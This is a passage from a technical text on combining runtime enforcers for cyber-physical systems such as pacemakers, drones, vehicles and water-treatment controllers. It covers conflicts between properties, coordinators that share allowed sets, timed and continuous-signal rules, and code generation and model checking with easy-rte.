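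Most controllers have several rules about the same actuator, so the condition rarely holds for all the properties at once. The designer can still use it to divide the properties into groups, keeping those that share signals together, and build one product per group. If the ten properties above fall into five pairs, the five products have at most 5 × 4² = 80 locations altogether.

The designer can also relax the condition for signals that an enforcer reads but does not edit. Besanson describes a graph of controls with an arrow from one to another whenever a correction by the first can change the second's verdict. A cautious version for editing enforcers has an arrow whenever the first enforcer edits a signal that appears in the second one's property. If the arrows form no cycle, the designer can order the chain so that every arrow points forwards, and no enforcer then changes a signal that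 an earlier one's property depends on.

In the running example, one enforcer could prevent A and B from occurring together by deleting B, and a second could remove R whenever B is present. The second enforcer checks B, which the first edits, so the arrow leads from the first to the second and the first runs earlier. Each enforcer must be able to satisfy its property by editing only its own signals, whatever the values of the other signals, so each property must pass the stricter enforceability test. Two enforcers that both edit a signal mentioned in both properties always form a cycle, so this method does not help with competing rules for one actuator.

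### Enforcers that only switch signals off

Rules for the same actuator can still be compatible if they are all prohibitions. If a run satisfies "never both", "no repeats" or "odd ticks off", it still satisfies that rule after an enforcer switches off any signals in any ticks. If every property is like this, every enforcer edits only by switching signals off, and all the enforcers update their locations from the event that leaves the chain, then the chain is correct whatever order the enforcers are in.

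Suppose the run released so far satisfies all the properties. In the next tick, the first enforcer switches off enough signals to satisfy its own property, and the second then edits the result in the same way to satisfy its own. The second edit cannot break the first property, because that property still holds when more signals are switched off. Likewise, no later edit can break a property that an earlier enforcer has satisfied, so the event that leaves the chain satisfies every property.

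No enforcer can get stuck. If its property is enforceable, some safe event exists, and switching off all the signals in that event gives another safe event. The event with every signal off is therefore safe for all the properties in every tick, so the product has no blocking location. In the input step, an input that one enforcer accepts remains acceptable after the others remove signals from it, because an output with every signal off will complete it.

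An enforcer is still sound if it tracks only what it passed on instead of the final event. Its record contains some extra signals, but its property still holds when they are removed. However, such an enforcer can violate transparency. Suppose "no repeats" comes first, "odd ticks off" comes second, and the program emits R in ticks 1 and 2. The second enforcer removes R in tick 1. If the first enforcer still has that R in its record, it removes R in tick 2 as a repeat, although the environment has not received any R.

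A designer can check whether a property qualifies by running two copies of its automaton together. In each tick, the second copy receives the first copy's event with any selection of signals switched off. The property fails if the second copy can reach the violating location while the first has not. For example, "G may be on only after R has been on" fails because switching off R but not G leaves G on without an earlier R. For an automaton with four non-violating locations, the check explores at most 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of locations.

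The chain may remove more outputs than it needs to. Suppose the outputs are P, Q and S, one rule forbids emitting P and Q together, and the other forbids emitting Q and S together. The program emits all three. If the first enforcer removes P and the second removes Q, only S is left, whereas removing Q alone would have satisfied both rules.

For some signals, such as the hoist's brake, the safe value is on. The proof still works if each signal has one safe value and every property stays satisfied when an enforcer sets signals to their safe values. The main limitation is that this condition excludes obligations, such as a pacemaker rule that sets a maximum pause between beats. If all of a pacemaker's rules met the condition with off as the safe value, the pacemaker could satisfy them by never pacing.

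### Why checking the result again is not enough

When edits can interfere, one remedy is to check the final event against every property. Besanson proposes this for controls on AI agents. After the controls make their corrections, the system recomputes every value that depends on them, such as the total price of an order, and every control then checks the final action. If any control rejects the action, the system does not carry it out. Besanson shows that every action the system carries out satisfies all the controls, assuming, among other things, that the number of corrections is bounded and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action.

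A purchase order can wait for a person to review it, but an editing enforcer has to release an event in the same tick, so it needs a different event if the final check fails. Running the chain again may not produce a safe one. The hoist's two enforcers, for example, alternate forever between the same two unsafe events. The final check can detect a failure, but preventing one requires more information before the event is chosen.

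### Sharing allowed sets

Instead of choosing an event, each enforcer can report all the events that are safe for its property. A coordinator then chooses one that is safe for all of them. In every tick:

1. Each enforcer reports the set of complete events that lead from its current location to a non-violating one.
2. The coordinator takes the intersection of these sets.
3. It reads the input x. If some event in the intersection has the input x, it sets x′ = x. Otherwise, it takes x′ from another event in the intersection.
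4. The program runs once on x′ and returns the output y.
5. If (x′, y) is in the intersection, the coordinator sets y′ = y. Otherwise, it chooses a y′ for which (x′, y′) is in the intersection.
6. The coordinator releases (x′, y′) and sends it to every enforcer, and each enforcer updates its location from that event.

The enforcers' current locations together form a location of the product automaton, and the intersection contains exactly the events that keep the product out of qᵥ. If the coordinator and a monolithic enforcer built without step 4 of its construction choose events by the same rule, they therefore make the same edits. If the product has no blocking location, all five requirements hold for the conjunction.

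For the hoist, the rule that the second motor stays off allows 000, 001, 100 and 101, and the other rule allows 110 and 001. Only 001 is in both sets, so the coordinator releases it. Sharing sets also removes the ambiguity that makes merging fail, because the enforcers for "at least one" and "equal" may both output 11 but have different allowed sets. The coordinator can still choose the nearest event, and this is now safe because it chooses only from the intersection.

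The enforcers must report allowed events as input-output pairs, not as separate sets of inputs and outputs. With the rules "if A then R" and "if A then not R", both enforcers would allow A as an input, so a coordinator that intersected only the inputs would let A through and then find no output that satisfies both rules. The only (A, R) pairs that both rules allow are (0, 0) and (0, 1). A is absent from both, so a coordinator that intersects the pairs deletes A before the program runs.

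Step 6 keeps each enforcer's state consistent with the actual run. In the example with "no long silence" and "odd ticks off", the first enforcer now receives the event without R in tick 1. In tick 2, its set contains only events with R on, so the coordinator switches R on.

The enforcers can also be connected in a chain, where each one intersects its own set with the set it receives and passes on the result. The final set is the same whatever order the enforcers are in. Ordinary chains fail because their enforcers pass on a single event too early, not because they are connected in series.

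Sharing sets takes memory and computation in every tick. A system with m Boolean signals has 2ᵐ events, so a set written out in full takes 2ᵐ bits. This is 16 bits per enforcer for the four pacemaker signals and about a billion for 30 signals. An enforcer can instead represent its set as a logical formula, which may be short. Finding an event that satisfies all the formulas is then a satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

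### Delayed conflicts still need a check in advance

Sharing sets does not prevent delayed conflicts, because the sets cover only the current tick. With "acknowledge" and "no repeats", the coordinator passes (1, 1) in the first tick. In the second tick the intersection is empty, so the coordinator has nothing to release.

The designer therefore has to look for blocking locations in the product before the system runs. If there are any, the coordinator also needs information about which combinations the removal procedure deleted, so that it can exclude events leading to them. In this example, only events with both A and R lead to the blocking location, so adding an enforcer for a third rule, "A and R never occur together", makes the combination equivalent to the monolithic enforcer. In other cases the deleted combinations may not reduce to such a short rule, and the coordinator then needs a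 table of them.

A faster test sometimes makes the full search unnecessary. If a single event is safe from every non-violating location of every automaton, it is in the intersection in every tick, so no combination can be blocking. For the ten properties with four locations each, this means checking a candidate event against 40 locations instead of searching through a million combinations. Properties that survive switching off always pass, because the event with every signal off can serve as the candidate. "Acknowledge" and "no repeats" fail because R must be on in a₁ and off in n₁. A failure does not prove that a conflict exists, but the designer can use it to identify which properties to examine together.

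### Adding policies to drones and 3D printers

Two studies have measured how composed enforcers grow as a designer adds policies. *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Panda, Baird and colleagues, 2023) presents a compositional framework that treats each new security policy as a patch. Software makers already patch ordinary programs when new attacks appear, but there was no known way to incrementally patch systems that control physical equipment. In a case study on a drone swarm, compile time, compiled size and execution time grew linearly with the number of policies, and the framework avoided the state explosion of monolithic composition.

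Baird, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems*, composed policies in parallel and built the enforcers in hardware because software enforcers can have security flaws of their own. Their policies counter a set of attacks on a 3D printer that uses melted plastic filament. The number of logic elements and registers, the basic parts of a digital circuit, grew linearly with the number of policies, and the parallel enforcers could run at higher clock frequencies than existing serial ones.

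The difference in clock frequency is consistent with the structure of the circuits. If a chain has to finish within one clock cycle, the signal must pass through every enforcer in turn during that cycle, so ten policies require ten stages. Parallel enforcers run at the same time, and combining their ten results in pairs adds only four stages.

The thesis *Novel Formal Methods for the Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* also reports that parallel composition scales better on policies for a 3D printer. It describes "runtime enforcer attacks" on drone communication that succeeded in a simulator, which is a further reason to protect enforcers.

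Linear growth is strong evidence that composition scales, and it may determine whether enforcement is practical at all for a drone or printer with many policies. But ten separate enforcers take up ten times the space of one whether or not their properties are compatible, so a designer who adds a policy as a patch still has to check it for conflicts with the existing ones.

### Enforcers that combine sets of safe actions

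Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute of Carnegie Mellon University have built enforcers for drones that share sets in much the way described above. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niz, Andersson and Moreno define an enforcer in terms of the physical system's state s, such as a drone's position and heading, instead of a location in an automaton. The enforcer acts once per period P. The definition has the following parts:

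- φ is the set of safe states, for example all positions inside a virtual fence.
- C is the set of enforceable states. It is a part of φ, and from each state in it some action is certain to lead to another state in C.
- μ(s) is a set of actions that keep the system in C from the state s.

If the controller's action is in μ(s), the enforcer passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from μ(s). C has the same role as the locations that remain after removing the blocking ones. A drone flying fast towards the fence may still be inside φ but outside C, because it can no longer stop in time. The test for a safe action is stricter than for enforcers that can also edit inputs, because every state the action could lead to must be in C.

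Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019), in *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, add a utility U(s, α), a number that expresses how good the action α is in the state s. de Niz (2019), in *Formal Methods of Assurance for CPS*, gives the rules for combining two such enforcers:

| Rule | If μ₁ and μ₂ have actions in common | If they have none |
|---|---|---|
| Without conflict | any common action | not covered |
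| Priority | any common action | any action in μ₁ |
| Utility | the common action with the highest U₁ + U₂ | the action in μ₁ with the highest U₁ + U₂ |

Utility gives the designer a more informative way to choose among safe actions than counting the signals changed. For example, a pacemaker enforcer could give a low utility to every event that lacks a ventricular pulse. The utility rule is incomplete when the sets have no actions in common, because Andersson and colleagues define each utility only for its enforcer's own safe actions. U₂ then has no value for any action in μ₁. The designer would have to extend U₂ to unsafe actions, perhaps by scoring each one on how far it would take the system outside the second property.

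These rules use the sum of the utilities only after the intersection has excluded the unsafe actions. If the sum alone decided, a high score for one property could outweigh a violation of another. Besanson works out when this happens in a system where each control scores an action from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning a veto. The system adds up the weighted scores and accepts the action if the total reaches a threshold. A vetoed action can get through exactly when the threshold is no higher than the total weight of the controls minus the smallest weight. With three controls of weight 1, for example, a vetoed action can reach a threshold of 2 but not 2.5. Among the 264 settings of weights and thresholds that Besanson checked, the worst accepted 48 of the 98 combinations of responses that included a veto.

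To combine sets without listing their members, Andersson and colleagues write each μ as a logical formula over the state and the action. The intersection is then the conjunction of the formulas. A solver called Z3 determines whether any action satisfies it and, if so, finds one. Solving time is unpredictable, and although De Niz and colleagues tried several ways of reducing it by caching, they never obtained a guaranteed upper limit. Their design also handles unverified software that runs past its deadline, by issuing a simple hover command just before the deadline. In their experiments, this mechanism also issued the command when the solver took too long, and it kept the drone inside the fence. However, a default command has to be safe for every property, and hovering would not keep a drone away from another one flying towards it.

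### What happened when two drone rules conflicted

Andersson and colleagues tested the priority rule on two small Parrot drones that people flew with game controllers. One enforcer kept a drone inside a virtual fence, and the other kept the drones a minimum distance apart. Eight cameras tracked the drones' positions. When the first drone approached the second, the separation enforcer pushed the second away until it reached the fence.

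The drone stopped at the fence when the fence property ranked first, and the other drone came too close. When separation ranked first, the drone kept its distance but left the fenced area. Each enforcer worked, but in both cases the system violated the lower-ranked property.

In a delayed conflict, a state is in both enforcers' sets of enforceable states but may still lead to one where no action satisfies both properties. A drone near the fence with another drone approaching is in such a state. A set of enforceable states computed for the conjunction would exclude these states, so the enforcer would act earlier, for example by steering the drone sideways while it still had room. But if the enforcer does not control the approaching drone, and that drone is fast enough, there may be no states from which the enforcer can guarantee both properties. The designer then has to restrict the other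 drone too, or accept that one of the properties can fail.

With more than two enforcers, the algorithm of Andersson and colleagues drops the one with the lowest priority and tries again, until the remaining sets have an action in common. This can drop more enforcers than necessary. Suppose the outputs are R and G, and the rules in order of priority are "R on", "R off" and "G off". The first two conflict, but the algorithm drops "G off" first, and then drops "R off" because the conflict remains. If the program emits 11, the combination passes it, although 10 would have satisfied the first and third rules.

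A small change avoids this. The composition starts with the highest-ranked enforcer's allowed set and intersects it with each lower-ranked set in turn, skipping any set that would make the result empty. In the example, it skips "R off", keeps "G off" and releases 10. It needs one intersection per enforcer, and a property loses its protection only if it conflicts with the higher-ranked properties already included.

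### Weakening a property or ranking it

If the product has blocking locations, the designer can weaken one of the properties, rank the properties, or let the removal procedure exclude the runs that lead to those locations. Each option gives up a different guarantee.

Removal keeps every property in force but makes the enforcer edit events that the original properties allowed. For "acknowledge" and "no repeats", the enforcer deletes a request that arrives in the tick when an acknowledgement is due. Removal is suitable if those events are unimportant or probably false, but not if they are true measurements.

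Weakening gives up part of one property in every run so that the conjunction always holds. Suppose the designer changes "acknowledge" so that R may come in either of the two ticks after A, and one acknowledgement may answer two requests. The conflict then disappears, because R can become overdue only if it was off in the previous tick, and in that case "no repeats" allows it. The enforcer never has to delete a request, because every input has a safe output in every location. However, some acknowledgements come one tick later.

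The conflict between Roop's pacemaker rules has a similar solution. The designer can require a ventricular beat within 15 ticks of the atrial beat or, if the other rule still forbids a beat then, as soon as that rule allows one. With the earlier example timings, this moves the deadline from tick 25 to tick 40. The weakened rule makes the longer wait explicit, so a cardiologist can review whether a patient can tolerate it before anyone uses the device.

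Ranking leaves the properties unchanged but gives up soundness for the lower-ranked ones whenever properties conflict. The highest-ranked property still holds in every tick if it is enforceable on its own, and the enforcer passes any event that satisfies all the properties unchanged. Without analyzing the product, the designer cannot bound how often the lower-ranked properties fail.

Ranking also requires the designer to specify a location from which the lower-ranked enforcer resumes after a violation. Without one, a safety automaton cannot leave its violating location, so after one conflict the enforcer's allowed set would be empty and the coordinator would ignore it for the rest of the run. Choosing the location is easy for "no repeats", because the last event determines whether R was on. For a rule with a deadline, the designer must decide whether the count restarts from zero or the missed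 action remains due immediately.

The enforcers of Andersson and colleagues need no such restart, because their properties concern only the current state. The algorithm leaves out an enforcer while the system is outside that enforcer's set of enforceable states, and includes it again as soon as the system returns. In the meantime, nothing in the combination steers the system back. After the drone has crossed the fence, its return depends on the pilot or the remaining enforcers, unless the designer adds a recovery rule.

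Weakening properties is therefore preferable when the designer can find the conflict in advance and an acceptable compromise exists. Ranking them is better when the conflict depends on something the enforcer cannot control, such as another pilot's drone, and no useful versions of both properties would always hold.

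## Properties that involve time and continuous motion

The safety automata described so far measure time only in ticks, and a 50-tick deadline requires 50 locations. Rules for physical systems often have longer deadlines, and some concern what happens between ticks. Designers can choose among several richer languages for such rules.

| Language | What a rule can refer to | Example |
|---|---|---|
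| Tick-counting automata | Ticks since an event | B follows A within 5 ticks |
| Timed automata | Real time since an event | Heartbeats are at least 900 time units apart |
| Signal Temporal Logic | Values of a signal during a period | Speed stays at or below 30 until it reaches 0, between 5 and 10 seconds from now |
| Hybrid automata | Values that follow equations of motion | The car stays more than 10 metres behind the one in front |

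The simplest language that can express the rule is usually the best choice, because much more is known about combining enforcers for tick-counting automata than for the others.

### Counting ticks

*Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), by Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, uses tick-counting automata, which are safety automata with integer counters. A counter increases by one every tick, and a transition can reset it or depend on its value, so a 50-tick deadline needs one location and a counter.

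Counters make a rule shorter to write, and the enforceability test, the editing loop and the methods for combining editing enforcers all still apply. Once a counter exceeds the largest number in the rule, higher values make no difference, so a designer can replace each pair of location and counter value with an ordinary location. Counters don't reduce the number of combinations to check for conflicts, however. Two rules with 50-tick deadlines can have 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations, even if each rule is written with only one location.

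PRETgroup's example policy has an input A and an output B. A and B must alternate, starting with A, and must never occur in the same tick. B must also come within five ticks of A. The automaton waits for A in location s₀ and for B in s₁, and the counter v counts the ticks since A. The trace below uses the corrected version of the policy, in which B is still acceptable when v is 5 but its absence is not.

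| Tick | Location | v | A received | A passed on | B from program | B released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | s₀ | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | s₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | s₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | s₁ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | s₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | s₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | s₀ | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The enforcer removes the B in tick 1 because no A has come before it, and removes the A in tick 4 because no B has followed the previous A yet. In tick 7 the program emits nothing, so the enforcer adds the missing B. The program's own B arrives one tick late, and the enforcer removes it because the environment would otherwise receive two Bs for one A.

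An enforcer can usefully supply a missing output only if the output is itself the action that the rule requires, as a pacing pulse is. If B instead indicates that the program has finished a calculation, a B supplied by the enforcer meets the deadline but is false. The deletion in tick 4 is also a problem if A is a measurement. In that case, the designer should drop the requirement that A and B alternate.

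When the counter is at 5, Roop's automaton for the same rule has the same overlap as the uncorrected policy, although the slides require that at most one transition apply for any event. Designers who use counters should therefore check the transitions at the exact value of each deadline.

The enforcer maintains a minimum gap by removing outputs instead of adding them. In another of Roop's examples, the pacemaker may not pace the ventricle until three ticks after the last ventricular beat. The pacemaker emits four pulses in eleven ticks, and the enforcer lets two of them through.

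### Clocks that measure real time

Timed automata use real-valued clocks instead of counters, so they suit events that can arrive at any moment. One of Roop's examples requires at least 900 time units between R waves, the peaks that mark ventricular beats in an electrocardiogram. A clock resets at every R wave. If R waves occur at times 208 and 451, the clock reads 243 at the second, and the automaton moves to its violating location.

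Real time makes enforcers harder to chain. Without time, a buffering enforcer's output is a prefix of its input, so enforcers for two safety properties work in either order. When events are timed, a message sent at time 4 is a different event from the same message sent at time 3, so an enforcer that delays events no longer outputs a prefix of its input.

An example shows how a chain of enforcers can fail. Suppose one rule bars a server from sending messages from time 2 up to 4 and from 6 up to 8, and a second rule, for network maintenance, bars sending from 4 up to 6. Both rules are safety properties. Each enforcer delays a message until the earliest time its own rule permits. A message arrives at time 3.

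- If the server's enforcer comes first, it delays the message to 4. The network's enforcer then delays it to 6, which the server's rule forbids.
- If the network's enforcer comes first, it passes the message at 3. The server's enforcer then delays it to 4, which the network's rule forbids.

A single enforcer for both rules would send the message at 8. The chain fails because a further delay can move a message from a permitted period into a forbidden one. Rules that only forbid sending before a certain time would not cause this problem, since delaying a message further cannot violate them.

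Enforcing timed properties in series does not work in general, but *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* identifies syntactic conditions on timed automata under which it works for any set of safety properties whose automata meet them. The paper gives examples of such automata and evaluates a prototype. When the conditions hold, the designer can avoid building a monolithic enforcer.

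A pacemaker cannot delay events, so its designer would do better to convert real-time limits into ticks, as Roop does. The conversion should make each rule slightly stricter. With a tick of 20 milliseconds, a limit of 150 milliseconds is 7.5 ticks, so a deadline should be rounded down to 7 ticks and a minimum gap up to 8.

### Rules about continuous signals

The basic statements of Signal Temporal Logic compare a signal, such as speed or electric current, with a limit, as in "speed is at most 30". The operator "until" requires one statement to hold until a second becomes true, which must happen within a given time window. "Release" requires one statement to hold throughout the window unless another has become true earlier.

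*Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* presents an enforcer that works in three steps:

1. It reduces the signal to the moments when a basic statement becomes true or false, plus the start of the signal and the ends of the time window.
2. It passes these moments to a timed automaton, which outputs either "no change" or a statement that the signal must be made to satisfy.
3. If a change is necessary, it computes the nearest value that satisfies this statement and leaves the truth of the other statements as it was.

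In the paper's example, x₁ must be at least 0.7 until x₂ reaches 0.5, which must happen between times 4 and 5. But x₁ is too low from 0 to 0.5, from 2.2 to 3.2, and again from 4.5. The enforcer corrects x₁ at the start of each of these periods. At 4.7, x₂ reaches 0.5. The rule requires x₁ to be at least 0.7 at that moment too, so the enforcer corrects it once more and then leaves both signals unchanged.

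The case studies concern autonomous vehicles:

- In the stopping case, the speed must stay at or below 30 until it reaches 0, between 5 and 10 seconds from the start. The signal exceeds 30 in four places, and the enforcer corrects only those.
- In the charging case, the current must stay below 10 from 2 to 10 seconds, unless the voltage has already reached 4.2 volts.
- In the deceleration case, the wheels and the motor control must each satisfy the same rule as in the stopping case.

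A Python prototype took between 0.077 and 0.339 milliseconds to process signals with 2 to 20 violations. It is fast partly because the automaton already specifies which statement to correct, so the enforcer does not have to explore possible futures while the system runs.

The deceleration case enforces two rules with a single monolithic enforcer, built from the product of their automata. The automaton for each "until" rule has four locations, so the product has up to 16. The case does not test competing corrections, because the wheels and the motor have separate signals. If one rule required a signal to be at least 5 from time 0 to 4, and another required the same signal to be at most 3 from time 3 to 6, the product would still exist, but no value would satisfy both rules between times 3 and 4. The paper's guarantee of minimal change assumes that a suitable value exists, so the designer has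 to check this in advance.

The enforcer also has no model of how quickly a signal can change. In the stopping case, the automaton requires no correction before the deadline as long as the speed is below 30. If the vehicle is still moving at 20 after ten seconds, the enforcer sets the speed to 0 immediately, but a real vehicle needs time to stop.

Waiting for the deadline can also make the correction larger than necessary. Suppose the speed falls to 1 after seven seconds and then returns to 20. Changing the 1 to 0 would satisfy the rule, but the enforcer waits and has to change 20 to 0 at the deadline. The paper defines minimal modification over the whole signal, and its enforcer does not achieve that here because it makes the smallest correction available at each moment, without access to the signal's later values.

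### Acting before the next tick

Hybrid automata add the missing model of motion. Each location has differential equations that describe how quantities such as speed and distance change, and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer uses these equations to compute whether an invariant will fail before the next tick. If so, it issues a command at the moment of failure instead of waiting for the tick.

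In the cruise-control example, the car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second). The controlled car starts 95 metres behind it at 10 metres per second, and the distance must stay above 10 metres. A faulty controller accelerates too often, and without an enforcer the distance eventually falls below the limit. In the enforced run, the car may accelerate only while the distance is above 100 metres, and it must start slowing down at 70 metres.

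| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Controller's command | Enforcer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.89 | 10 | accelerate | no change |
| 1.29 | 100.02 | 10 | – | accelerate |
| 3 | 104.74 | 12.72 | accelerate | accelerate |
| 5.22 | 99.98 | 19.38 | – | cruise |
| 6 | 95.64 | 19.38 | cruise | cruise |
| 9 | 79.17 | 19.38 | accelerate | no change |
| 10.67 | 69.99 | 19.38 | – | decelerate |
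| 15 | 55.56 | 15.04 | no change | no change |

The enforcer delays the first acceleration, suppresses the one at 9 seconds, and inserts two commands between ticks. By 15 seconds the car is only 1.15 metres per second faster than the car ahead and is still slowing down, so the distance between them never falls much below 55 metres.

This large margin comes from the automaton, which is much stricter than the 10-metre rule. Sarwar and colleagues base its limits on a curve of safe speeds that assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At 70 metres the curve permits about 30 metres per second, but the enforcer slowed the car from 19.38 metres per second. Transparency requires the enforcer to leave a command unchanged only if the automaton allows it, so an enforcer that works correctly will still intervene unnecessarily if the automaton is too cautious.

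The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, or about 0.5% of the one-second tick. With a 10-millisecond tick, it would use nearly half the available time. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest response could take. The method works only for kinds of hybrid automata for which the necessary predictions are computable.

A safety margin can often make discrete-time properties adequate for systems of this kind, although Su considers them unsuitable. At the case study's maximum speed of 120 km/h, the car approaches the one in front at 19.4 metres per second, so the distance can shrink by 19.4 metres in a one-second tick but by less than 20 centimetres in a 10-millisecond tick. With the shorter tick, the designer can add 20 centimetres to the required distance and use a tick-based enforcer, which is easier to combine with others. The required distance must still allow for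 braking.

Sarwar and colleagues treat only one property and one enforcer. Their enforcer can insert a command at any moment, so combining several like it would be harder than combining editing enforcers. For example, a rule about the car behind might forbid braking when the rule about the car in front requires it. If the enforcers shared their allowed sets, a coordinator would have to compare them before every inserted command as well as at every tick. It would also have to predict the car's motion under both rules together, so that it could act before the rules conflict.

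### One enforcer for each controller

In some work on industrial plants, composition means running several enforced controllers side by side, not enforcing several properties on one controller. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu's *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020) considers networks of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and valves. Malware may have infected some of the controllers. Each controller repeats a scan cycle in which it reads sensors, communicates with other controllers, sends commands, and then signals the end of the cycle. Its enforcer runs on a separate, trusted device.

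During a cycle, the enforcer passes on the actions that its property allows and suppresses the rest. If the controller signals the end of the cycle too early, the enforcer performs the remaining actions itself before the next cycle begins. Lanotte and colleagues assume that a controller needs less than half of its maximum cycle time, so the enforcer has enough time to do this.

Their case study is a simplified water treatment plant with three tanks. Each tank has its own controller, and each controller has one property:

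- The controller of tank 1 must close the valve to tank 2 within a set number of cycles after a request to open it, so that tank 2 does not overflow.
- The controller of tank 2 may not request both opening and closing within three cycles, because rapid switching wears out the valve.
- The controller of tank 3 may switch on its pump only after sensing a high water level in the same cycle, so that the pump does not run dry.

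Lanotte and colleagues proved that each enforced controller satisfies its own property, whatever the rest of the network does. The time to build an enforcer grows only with the product of the property's size and the number of possible actions. These enforcers, like editing enforcers that share no signals, cannot undo each other's edits, so an engineer can add a fourth controller without changing the other three enforcers.

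The theorem does not cover two enforcers on one controller. Suppose one rule requires the controller of tank 1 to close the valve within two cycles of a request to open it, and another forbids reversing the valve within three cycles. The first rule's enforcer would add a command to close that the second rule's enforcer would suppress. The property language has sequence, choice and repetition but not conjunction, so the designer would have to combine the two rules by hand.

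Even with one property per controller, the guarantee covers only the recorded actions, not the physical state of the water. When an enforcer completes a cycle, it may also emit sensor events, and the published rules don't specify which allowed sequence it follows. If the controller of tank 3 ended its cycle without reporting a water level, the enforcer could emit "level high" and then switch on the pump, even if the tank were empty. This sequence would satisfy the property, but the pump would run dry. The designer can prevent this by making the enforcer choose the "level low" sequence whenever the reading is missing.

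## Compiling, checking and measuring the combined enforcer

After choosing the properties and how to combine their enforcers, a designer must turn the enforcers into code or a circuit that runs within the tick. PRETgroup's tool, easy-rte, generates enforcers from written policies and prepares them for automatic checking. It extends a Python implementation that handled only Boolean signals in SCCharts, a graphical synchronous language. easy-rte accepts signals of any type and works with any C program.

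### From policy text to running code

A policy file starts with an interface, which lists every signal with its type and direction. The policy itself lists the locations and the transitions out of each one. For example, `-> s0 on (!A and B)` sends the run to s₀ when B arrives without A. Getting from this text to a running enforcer takes four steps:

1. A parser converts the policy into an XML file, which other tools can also read.
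2. A compiler finds a correction for each transition into the violating location. If the designer has written one after the keyword "recover", the compiler uses it. Otherwise, it works one out and prints it for the designer to review.
3. The compiler writes the enforcer in C or in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.
4. The designer connects the controller. In C, the designer supplies one function that computes outputs from inputs, and the enforcer calls it after editing the inputs. The Verilog enforcer contains no such call, so the designer has to wire the controller to it.

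*Mitigation of Cyber-physical Attacks in Industry 4.0 using Secure Function Blocks* (Wu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) extends the tool to IEC 61499, a standard for building industrial control systems from reusable blocks. The enforcer has an input block and an output block. Unlike two independent one-way enforcers, these blocks share the current location and counters, and the output block also receives the edited inputs.

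In their short generated code for the alternating A and B policy, the input block deletes any A while the enforcer is waiting for B. The output block adds one to the counter v, and returns to s₀ if B is present. When v reaches 5, it sets B to 1 and returns to s₀. This matches the written rule, which allows B five ticks after A, but not the automaton that Wu and colleagues draw, where every event at a count of 5 is a violation, even one with B. The designer therefore needs to check the generated code as well as the policy.

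### When to put the enforcer in hardware

An enforcer in C is enough if the designer trusts the processor, but it cannot control the hardware it runs on, and it stops if the processor stops. For designers who don't trust the processor, PRETgroup suggests using Verilog to put the enforcer on custom hardware connected to the microcontroller.

Roop also argues for implementing the enforcer in hardware on security grounds. An enforcer can edit every signal, so a faulty or compromised one could be catastrophic. An attacker may be able to alter a software enforcer, whereas a manufacturer can make a circuit permanent. A circuit is also easier to analyse because the analysis covers only the enforcer. Analysis of a software enforcer may also have to cover the operating system and a model of the processor.

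However, doctors can reprogram a pacemaker's timing after implanting it, and a permanent enforcer would go on enforcing the old limits. The manufacturer also could not add a policy with a patch. A reprogrammable chip avoids both problems, but an attacker might be able to change the enforcer.

Roop sets the system's failure rate equal to the enforcer's, because the enforcer takes over when the pacemaker fails but has no backup itself. This reasoning holds only for pacemaker failures that the policies cover. For example, a pulse at the right time but the wrong voltage would satisfy all of Roop's timing rules.

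### What the model checkers prove

A model checker searches for a case in which a program or circuit breaks a stated condition. easy-rte uses CBMC for C and EBMC for Verilog, and generates the file each one needs. In these files, the inputs, the controller's outputs, and the enforcer's location and internal variables can take any value. The checker looks for a combination of values from which the enforcer enters the violating location.

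Roop states the condition for a single tick. If the enforcer is in location q and receives (x, y), it releases (x′, y′) and moves to q′. The checker must show that if q ≠ qᵥ, then q′ ≠ qᵥ. Checking one tick is enough by induction, because the enforcer starts outside qᵥ and every tick that begins outside qᵥ also ends outside it. The check is fast because the checker need not explore long runs.

Starting from arbitrary values makes the check stricter than necessary. For the A and B policy, the check covers a count of 9, which the enforcer never reaches because it supplies B at 5. Code that supplied B only when v = 5 would fail, but the generated code avoids this failure by testing v ≥ 5. When a check fails because of an impossible case, the designer can exclude that case with an assumption, but must then prove the assumption too.

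PRETgroup reports that its version of this policy passes the CBMC check, although two of the policy's transitions apply when B arrives when the count is 5. The check shows that the code never enters the violating location, but it does not show that the policy is unambiguous.

### What the proof leaves out

A policy can pass the check and still be wrong. Two of Roop's pacemaker rules conflict when one requires a ventricular beat while the other still forbids it. Roop states the prohibition in two versions. If it covers any ventricular beat, sensed or paced, no event is safe, so the check should fail and reveal the conflict. If it covers only pacing pulses, the check passes because the enforcer can satisfy both rules by reporting a sensed beat that never happened.

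The check covers only soundness, so an enforcer that makes needless edits can also pass.

The enforcer's events may also differ from what actually happens in the system. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* gives the example of a data breach at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company. The rule might have been that only authenticated users may access a programming interface. One component correctly decided whether to permit each access it received, but another failed to report accesses through an older interface. Similarly, a proof about a pacemaker enforcer assumes that its AS input really comes from the atrium.

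Proving each enforcer correct separately does not prove that their combination is correct. In the chain with "no long silence" and "odd ticks off", both enforcers would pass their separate checks, because each one's own record satisfies its rule. To verify the chain, the model checker has to test whether the released events can take any property's monitor to its violating location.

If all the locations can take any value, this check will often fail on cases where an enforcer and its monitor start in different locations. The designer can assume that they start each tick in the same location, as long as the checker also proves that they end it in the same location. An enforcer whose location can diverge from its monitor's will fail this second proof.

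### Five pacemaker rules in one circuit

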